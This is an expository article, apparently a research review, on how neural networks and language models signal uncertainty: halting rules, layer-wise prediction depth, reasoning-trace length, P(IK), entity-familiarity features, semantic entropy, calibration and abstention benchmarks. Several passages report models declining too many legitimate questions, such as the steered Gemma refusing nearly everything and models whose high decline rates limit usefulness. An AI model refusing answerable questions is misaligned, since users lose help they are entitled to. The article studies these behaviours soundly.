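If each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −0.95, the state settles slowly. With η = 0.5, the factor becomes 0.5 × (−0.95) + 0.5 = 0.025, and the state settles almost immediately at the same fixed point. However, the controller can also end a run because the steps have become too short, which does not show that the state has converged.

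Movahedi and colleagues compared the two kinds of halting on a task that requires tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. They trained the networks on series of 32 rearrangements and tested them on series of 128. The comparison model was a TRM with an extra layer suited to the task. One version of the task allowed every possible rearrangement, and the other allowed only half of them.

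| Network | Half of the rearrangements | All rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, fixed number of updates | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| TRM, learned halting | 65.3% | 96.2% |
| FPRM, stops on convergence | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Learned halting lowered the TRM's accuracy by 26 percentage points on one version and by almost nothing on the other. Even there, the network learned to adjust the number of updates in only a few training runs and used the maximum in the rest. FPRM took more updates on longer series and remained accurate. The networks differ in more than their halting rules, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows. It shows that a learned rule can stop at the wrong time on inputs longer than those in training.

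A network can also converge to a wrong fixed point. On Sudoku, FPRM stopped on wrong answers far more often than Park and Rusch's network, but on mazes with a single solution the gap was small, 1.8% against 1.5%. When Park and Rusch combined FPRM's main layers with their own method of updating the state, the combined network stopped on every Sudoku, typically after more than 12,000 updates, and was wrong on 23% of them.

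Their Sudoku results also show the difference between using a signal and representing ignorance. Their network stopped on 98.0% of the puzzles and solved 97.9% of all puzzles, so almost none of the remaining 2%, which reached the limit of 35,000 updates, can have been right. Reaching the limit was therefore an almost perfect sign that the network did not have the answer. The large residual triggered another update each time until the limit, and the network then produced a grid in the same form as any other. An added instruction to print "no solution found" at the limit would have reported the failure. The same instruction would not have worked for FPRM, because it stopped on every puzzle.

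### Monitors built from several parts

IBM's question-answering program Watson had such a connection when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. For each clue, it generated many candidate answers, and many separate programs scored the evidence for each. A model trained on past clues with known answers combined the scores into a confidence for each candidate. A process inside Watson then compared the highest confidence with a threshold, which varied with the state of the game, and pressed the buzzer only if the confidence exceeded it. Watson did not use settling time to calculate the confidence.

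In the final round, every contestant has to answer. Given a clue about a US city whose airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War, Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" and bet only $947. The right answer was Chicago. Watson was badly wrong, but the question marks and the small bet showed that its confidence was low. It had a signal of its own uncertainty, had access to that signal and reported it, which a system needs to do to know that it does not know an answer.

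CLARION, a model of human cognition by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, combines neural networks with explicit rules and has a separate metacognitive subsystem. This subsystem can observe the other parts, set goals, change how the other parts learn, and interrupt them. A designer still has to decide which signals the subsystem reads, and it can detect ignorance only from signals that differ between known and unknown answers.

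*S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026) applies a hybrid monitor to an iterative solver. Two explicit quantities, named after hormones, accompany the solver's state. "Clarifine" rises as the remaining error and the uncertainty of the output fall, and "Confusionin" stays high while the problem is unresolved. The solver finishes when its state has almost stopped changing, Clarifine is high enough and Confusionin is low enough. Otherwise, it stops at a fixed limit. Slaoui records the two outcomes separately, so a run cut off at the limit does not count as finished.

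On mazes that the solver could complete, this hybrid rule reduced the average number of cycles from 20.00 to 11.31 without changing the results. It also continued through "deceptive plateaus", where the state stops moving before the problem is solved, because the output was still uncertain. A rule based on the residual alone stopped there. When Slaoui added random noise that affected all the signals alike, the additional signals brought no advantage, since a second signal helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

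Explicit thresholds can still be wrong. Slaoui's stopping condition first required Clarifine to reach 0.70, which it could never do with the default settings. The threshold is now 0.50. Earlier versions of the framework made more use of such signals and could answer, ask for clarification or abstain.

### What a database can list

Missing information seems easier to detect in a symbolic database than in a neural network. A search for a capital that is not in the table returns no record, whereas a neural network would usually produce a plausible city. If the table has a row for every country and leaves unknown capitals blank, a program can list every missing capital. A neural network has no such rows, so nobody can read a list of missing facts from its weights.

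But the blanks show missing capitals only for countries in the table. A table compiled before South Sudan became independent in 2011 doesn't list the country, so it has no blank to show that Juba is missing.

Many databases avoid the problem with the *closed-world assumption*, named by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter in 1978, which treats whatever the database does not contain or imply as false. This is sensible for an airline's own timetable, where an unlisted flight does not exist, but dangerous for a list of harmful drug combinations, where a missing entry may only mean that nobody has studied that pair. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry means "unknown". This represents gaps in the data accurately, but a statement's absence is no longer enough to conclude that it is false.

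A missing record is therefore an excellent signal of what the database contains, but a much weaker signal about the world. It also doesn't reveal records that are present but wrong.

### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor that approves every answer unless it detects a known sign of error makes a closed-world assumption, because it treats any answer without such a sign as correct. It learned in training how the system behaves when it fails on familiar inputs, but the system may look normal while failing on an unfamiliar one. The monitor then does not detect that the system doesn't know the answer. For example, learned halting reduced accuracy on longer series of rearrangements.

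A second monitor that checks the first also learns from a limited set of examples, so it would need a monitor too, and so on. Suppose a task network makes 100 mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and a monitor catches 70. If a second monitor catches 70% of mistakes independently of the first, both miss only 9. If the second monitor reads the same state and learned from the same examples as the first, it may miss the same 30. Slaoui's noise experiment shows the same dependence between signals on a small scale.

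No number of levels removes the logical limit either: the system can never point to a current example of its own second-order ignorance.

A check that does not depend on training can end the regress for some tasks. A Sudoku program, for example, can test a finished grid against the rules without a further monitor. Few questions come with such a check. For the others, an engineer can set the monitor to withhold answers by default and release one only when the system's state resembles those that accompanied verified right answers. The monitor then withholds answers when the state is unfamiliar, including some right answers to new kinds of question. It still fails when an unfamiliar input leads to a wrong answer in a state that looks just like one that accompanied a right answer.

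## Signs of settling in language models

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 32 layers uses all 32 whether the next word is easy or hard to predict, so it has no settling time in the strict sense. Researchers have measured three partial counterparts: the layer at which the top prediction stops changing, the number of passes in models that repeat a block of layers, and the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

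### The layer at which the prediction stops changing

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the state. After the last layer, an output stage turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this output stage to the states after earlier layers. This method, known as the *logit lens*, gives a provisional prediction for each layer. Suppose the leading tokens after the last six layers for "The capital of Australia is" are "the", "Sydney", "Sydney", "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Canberra". The *prediction depth* is the first layer after which the leading token stays the same, here the fourth of the six. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also records when the model's final prediction enters the top few candidates and stays there, which can happen earlier.

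Every prediction has a depth, because the last layer's answer always matches itself. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that had settled on its answer from one that would have changed it with one more layer. It has no equivalent of a run that never settles, which was the clearest sign of failure in the Sudoku networks.

The logit lens can also misrepresent what an earlier layer holds, because training fits the output stage only to states from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in a different form. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens "often brittle" and trained a separate correction for each layer. Their *tuned lens* predicted the final output better, but because it is trained to do so, it might also produce an answer at a layer where the model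 has not yet reached one.

A more recent method, the J-lens, does not require training a correction. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the final state, averages this over many texts, and uses the average to translate earlier states. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the J-lens's readings from early layers are often noisy, and proposes a modified version. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A prediction depth therefore depends on the lens as well as the model. For example, if a lens cannot decode anything before layer 20, no token will appear to settle before then.

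In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to test whether wrong answers settle later than right ones. They gave multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets to five models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Prediction depth correlated positively with being wrong in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but the correlation exceeded 0.3 in only 27 and never reached 0.5. If half the answers are wrong and the depths follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67.

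In two of the five models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did well. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models might develop a stronger signal. The trend also means that the signal in those two models is weaker on datasets where they did poorly.

If a model's answer settles at the same layer every time, prediction depth carries no information about a particular question. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that the ranking of the answer options stabilises after a fixed layer, which is close to this case. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found that tokens settle late in most of the six open models studied, which leaves only a few layers in which easy and hard tokens could differ.

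### Models that repeat a block

*Looped language models* apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token, so their updates can be counted. One such model, Huginn-3.5B, has a state that keeps moving however long it runs. Without extra training, it can stop early when the probabilities for the next token barely change from one pass to the next. This change is a residual measured on the output instead of the state. Ouro, another looped model, can use a trained halting unit.

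*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) examines why an answer can stay fixed while its scores still change. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 0. Raising all three by 2 keeps their order, raising only A by 2 widens its lead, and raising only C by 2 leaves C in last place. A remains the answer in each case. A rule based only on the size of the update would have to allow for the worst case, in which A falls by 2 and B rises by 2, making B the answer.

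Luo and Yu compared two rules for deciding when an answer is final in the language models Huginn and Ouro. One ignores shifts common to all the options, and the other also considers which options gain. The second rule could declare an answer final earlier, by 22% to 34% of the total passes. However, they calculated this from completed runs, so the result shows when stopping would have been safe but does not give the model a way to tell during a run.

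Luo and Yu also ran Huginn for 32 updates on 128 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, and took its answer from the scores of the option letters. The table groups the questions by whether the answer after 16 updates matched the final one.

| Test | Same answer at 16 and 32 | Share right | Different answer | Share right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 108 | 37% | 20 | 20% |
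| ARC-Challenge | 99 | 18% | 29 | 31% |

Giving the same answer at both points predicted a right answer with an AUROC of 0.55 on MMLU and 0.43 on ARC-Challenge. With so few questions, neither is clearly different from chance. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn gave the same answer at both points 77% of the time but was right only 21% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing among four options, so a model can settle on a letter even when it cannot answer the question in this format.

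How researchers read the answer also affects whether it appears to have settled. On a smaller set of ARC-Challenge questions, Huginn's answers at updates 8, 16 and 24 differed from the final one 34% of the time when Luo and Yu scored the option letters. When they scored the full text of each option, using a prompt that did not list the options, the rate fell to 6%. The two methods gave the same final answer on only 10 of 32 questions.

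### Attractor Models and the disappearing search

Attractor Models have a settling time in the same sense as iterative networks. In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), an ordinary transformer makes a first guess at the output, and a second module repeatedly updates that guess. The updates stop when the residual, divided by the size of the state, falls below a threshold, or after a fixed maximum number of updates.

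During training, the first guess moved closer to the fixed point, and the number of updates needed soon fell to the minimum. In the finished models, with 140 to 770 million weights, quality peaked after a single update. The largest was about as good with no updates. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this *equilibrium internalization*. Parcae, an earlier looped model of the same size, kept improving until about the eighth pass.

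This improves efficiency, but it removes settling time as a signal. If nearly every token settles after one update, the AUROC of settling time is close to 0.5 however many predictions are wrong. A model can also settle quickly without having learned all the answers. In a smaller version with 60 million weights, 99.7% of tokens converged within the limit, although the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of only about 1 in 34. Much of that uncertainty arises because many words could follow a given phrase.

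Unlike the solver in Singh's equilibrium model, the updates here shape the first guess during training and become unnecessary only afterwards. Wrong first guesses might still lie slightly further from the fixed point, and someone could test whether that distance predicts errors. But training pulls the first guess towards the fixed point, so this distance shrinks whether or not the fixed point is right.

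### The length of written reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes a *trace*, often thousands of tokens long, before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace acts as a state that the model keeps extending. The trace ends when the model produces a closing marker. Its length therefore resembles settling time, but nothing has to converge before the model produces the marker.

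Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether the length of a model's reasoning trace predicts if its answer is right. They used ten datasets of mainly factual and multiple-choice questions and six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion weights and two with 7 billion. With shorter traces counted as more confident, length predicted right answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did, and their average AUROCs were within 0.03. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability that the model assigned to its whole response. Length worked best on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (0.810), and worst on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions (0.616).

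Trace length and stated confidence overlap only partly. Devic and colleagues scaled the two to the same average and spread, then added them. For the larger models, the sum did better than either alone in 110 of 120 tests. In one model studied in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), longer traces went with lower stated confidence (correlation −0.41), and controlling for difficulty weakened the correlation only to −0.36. However, *SELFDOUBT* describes both signals as inconsistent across models.

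In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared more signals on three newer models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1). They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and expert subjects. For the last column of the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by length and measured AUROC within each group.

| Signal | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
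|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer in a second pass | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Length was better than token probability, slightly better than agreement among ten answers, and much better than asking the model to assess itself. It fell to near chance in the last column by design, because length barely varies within a group. The other signals lost little there, which is more informative because it shows that most of what they detect is independent of length. The U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' method, multiplies the model's average uncertainty about the next token by a measure of how strongly its state at the end of the trace aligns with words expressing doubt.

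Results for length vary much more between types of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested six open models, two of them both with and without reasoning. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to format, arguing that length varies widely in mathematics and follows difficulty.

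Guessing also limits how well any signal can predict which multiple-choice answers are right. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, it knew the answers to 18.1% of the questions and guessed another 20.5% correctly. A perfect signal of knowledge would rank the known answers above every wrong one, but it could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Lucky guesses would then make up 53% of the right answers, so the highest possible AUROC would be 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735.

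Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has had reasoning training, but Althoubi's results on the MATH-500 benchmark indicate that this is not a general rule. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, and the best result came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Such training may still matter on factual and multiple-choice questions, where the answers of a model without it would probably vary little in length.

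### Other reasons for a long trace

A model takes more steps on a hard problem even when it solves it. On 10,000 mathematics questions, Devic and colleagues found that traces leading to correct answers were longer on harder questions. Length still predicted errors better than chance among questions of similar difficulty, so it reflects more than difficulty. But it predicted errors less well on hard questions that the model seldom answered correctly.

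*ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more strictly by comparing answers to the same problem. Two small models attempted each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. The comparison necessarily excludes every problem that a model always got wrong, including any it was unable to solve. It therefore shows that length can indicate a failed attempt at a problem the model sometimes solves, but not whether length can indicate that the model is unable to solve a problem.

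Training can also reward length directly. A common method called GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the number of tokens. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with GRPO and with a version that omits this division. On TriviaQA, the average wrong trace was 3.6 times as long as the average right one after ordinary GRPO, and 1.3 times as long after the version without the division.

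However, the bias did not create the signal. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after ordinary GRPO and 0.591 after the corrected version. A few extremely long wrong traces can greatly raise the average length, but they have little effect on the AUROC, which depends only on how the traces rank by length.

Devic and colleagues counted tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where a model is typically most uncertain how to continue, and found that the counts predicted errors about as well as length did. Longer responses tend to contain more of these tokens, so counting them may add little information beyond length. Althoubi's count of hedging words in Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a correction for length. However, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that hedging was denser in wrong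 answers on one of two reasoning tasks even after controlling for length, so on some tasks hedging may carry information that length does not.

On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with slightly better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to extract causal links from documents. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its attempts with the shortest reasoning traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The effect was small in every model and statistically significant in only two, but treating long traces as a sign of error would not have helped on this task.

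The length of a model's reasoning trace does not reliably show whether it has found the answer. A model can spend 30,000 tokens on a proof, abandon two approaches and succeed with the third. It may also write almost nothing before inventing "Hargreaves" as the first headmistress of a village school, because there is nothing to work out, and an invented fact may need no more writing than a remembered one.

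### Agreement within and between traces

How uncertainty changes over a trace can be more informative than the trace's length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used features of a model's token-by-token uncertainty, such as its slope, to predict whether the final answer would be right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC reached 0.801 by the 300th token, so the method can flag likely errors before the model finishes. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that, on competition problems, confidence rose clearly towards the end of correct traces but rose less or fell in wrong ones.

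Another approach is to ask the model for its answer at several points in the trace and see whether it changes. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once these answers agree, without telling it which answers are right. The probability that the model gives the marker that closes its reasoning then serves as a stopping score. Among answers that were already correct after the same number of tokens, this score predicted which would stay correct, with AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.706 in two comparisons. Since token count was held fixed, length alone would have scored 0.5. The result is evidence that the score detects stability, but a wrong answer that never changes also satisfies the training rule.

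Comparing separate traces usually works better but takes several times as much compute. Althoubi had each model answer every question eight times and measured how much the answers agreed. For the two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 and 0.939 on MATH-500, and 0.805 and 0.830 on the four other benchmarks. All four figures were slightly higher with reasoning switched off.

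The likely cause is that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. This rate rose in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also leaves fewer and harder problems unsolved, which alone could have produced the increase. But the rate still rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

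Agreement between traces cannot reveal an error when every trace makes the same mistake. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers to each question. Disagreement in meaning identified errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the answers varied, but only 0.46 when all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. Repeated runs of a Sudoku network likewise settle on the same wrong answer when the network's only attractor is wrong.

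## Stated confidence and refusal to answer in language models

Trace length and agreement among traces are external measurements, made after the model has written its answers. Researchers have also looked inside models for a signal present before the answer, and have compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model with 52 billion weights an extra output, P(IK), which estimates the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. To train it, they had the model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, training pushed P(IK) for that question towards two-thirds. The model produces this estimate from the question alone, before it writes an answer.

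The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the model got right more than half the time from the rest. The last column gives results after training on the first four tasks. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
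| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Discrimination carried over well from trivia to arithmetic, but only weakly to story completion and school mathematics. Calibration carried over less well. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia but mostly too low on the new tasks, and on story completion it was low for nearly every question.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although training had never included such articles.

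P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, not whether this particular model knows the answer. To test this, the researchers trained two models of equal size on different text and examined the trivia questions that only one of them got right. On questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

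Training adjusted all the model's weights along with the new output, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to produce this signal, but not that the signal existed before training.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of an existing signal. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Many of these directions, called *features*, correspond to something a person can recognise.

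Ferrando and colleagues asked two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one group. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

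The researchers then changed these features while the smaller model's chat version answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply.

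The model's refusals therefore depend on the signal, so the model has access to it. The removal experiment is stronger evidence than the strengthening experiment, which added a vector about twice as long as the state itself and could have disturbed the model in other ways. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the version of Gemma before chat training, so chat training probably connected an existing signal to refusal.

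Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default and features for known names suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-name features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

Both mechanisms resemble the early familiarity check in people and have the same weakness. If a model has learned a player's name but not his birthplace, the "known" feature still makes it more likely to answer.

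### Measuring how much the answers differ

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and calculate the spread across the groups. A second language model does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the simplest version is

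H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a program asks a model ten times for the first headmistress of the village school. The model answers "Hargreaves" four times, "Thornton" three times, "Pell" twice and "Ashworth" once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy H is 1.28. Ten different names would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. If the model answers "Canberra" all ten times when asked for Australia's capital, H is 0. Without grouping by meaning, "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" would count as three different answers.

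Semantic entropy, like agreement between traces, misses an error that the model repeats every time. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, which *HalluScan* (2026) would treat as a sign that the answer is grounded in fact.

A model that writes a single answer lacks this signal because, without the other nine answers, it has nothing to compare. Kadavath and colleagues gave a model some of this information by showing it five of its own answers before asking whether a particular one was right. This improved its judgement considerably for short answers, but less for long ones such as computer programs.

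### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The easiest way to get a model to report its confidence is to ask how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. The same hard-easy effect appears in people and in Wei and Wang's attractor network.

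Difficulty is hard to measure objectively, so Michael and colleagues designed a test in which the difficulty of each question can be calculated. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached, then has to guess their age at death and estimate the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance. Stated confidence averaged 53.5% for the five reasoning models, against a true chance of 54.2%, and 66.5% for the six chat models, against 52.8%. When the guess had to be within one year, stated confidence across all 11 models averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

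The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, the oldest chat model, was about 80% on average when the true chance was 53%. Its stated confidence hardly changed as questions got harder, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

Some newer models are much better calibrated, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell generated portraits from photographs. Among models tested in June 2026, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, the gap was 0.1 points. But its confidence was only 8.5 points higher on average when it was right than when it was wrong. The largest such difference was 12.4 points, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

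Calibration on one task is also a poor guide to calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol read values from charts with an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as confident, at 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. Models in the same study also answered 41 questions from a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents and 78.9% when it had to find them among others. Sánchez reports that confidence on this harder task was the same for right and wrong answers.

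### What a Brier score measures

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the *Brier score*, which is the average of

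(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

Five models had Brier scores worse (higher) than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, worse than the random guesser. A score above 0.25 proves miscalibration, because no perfectly calibrated model can exceed it. Flash-Lite scored above 0.25 and is therefore clearly miscalibrated, but a score of 0.20 would not be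 enough to show this.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the right figure for a pure guess. Their guesses were right more often than that, so the models were slightly underconfident. This is some of the best evidence that current models can recognise a question they have no way of answering, although such questions may be easy to recognise from their wording.

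The form of the question also affects the confidence a model reports. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain and asked for its confidence in three ways. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale up to 5. Someone who asked only for a number would conclude that the model rarely recognised its uncertainty.

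### Whether stated confidence follows internal signals

A model's report of its confidence can be inaccurate because its internal uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, or because the report doesn't match that uncertainty. To distinguish the two, researchers compare the model's stated confidence with its internal uncertainty, often measured by how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. They call agreement between the two *faithful calibration*. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" every time, a report of certainty is faithful but badly calibrated. A report of certainty about "Hargreaves" is unfaithful if the model's answers are split among four surnames.

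*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that both open and closed models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and confidently gave three different answers, all wrong. The disagreement was a clear sign that the chatbot did not know, but nothing in the wording of any single answer revealed this.

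*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes overconfident hallucinations to a mismatch between how much a model's answers vary in meaning and how much doubt its wording expresses. The mismatch is extreme in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when simply asked to give their confidence as a percentage, answer close to 100% more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

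Yet stated confidence is connected to the model's state. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports other researchers' finding that Gemma 3 27B stores information about its confidence at positions next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. This information includes more than the token probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that one direction in a model's state indicates whether the answer is likely to be right, and another, at right angles to it, indicates the confidence that the model will state. The state can therefore move along the first direction without changing its position along the second. Even so, the values along the two directions could rise and fall together from one question to the next.

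### How often models decline to answer

A model can also report ignorance by declining to answer. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and gives none for declining. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health and other fields, and one asks in what year a philosopher introduced a certain phrase. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's instructions, which tell the model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer.

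The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always declines scores 0. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. On one of its 2026 leaderboards, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If we ignore partly correct answers, its index of 46 means that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined only about 10%. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon led because it made fewer errors. Its accuracy was no higher than 68%, so it was wrong on at most about 14% of the questions.

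The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*: of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. A low rate can mislead on its own, because a program that always says "I don't know" has a rate of zero. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Judging by its name, the model presumably has about a billion weights. A model that small is unlikely to have answered many of the questions correctly, so it probably declined nearly all of them.

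Models with equal knowledge can decline to answer at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of a set of people and things correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and declined the remaining 31.2%, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and declined only 2.5%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, a rate that *KGHaluBench* describes as severely limiting their usefulness.

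Counting refusals is also unreliable because models refuse for reasons other than not knowing the answer. On *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals to supply a word from a book were about copyright. A refusal can also include made-up information. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and examined 64 refusals. In 11 of them, the model said it did not know the concept but then made false claims about related ones.

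### Why grading rewards guessing

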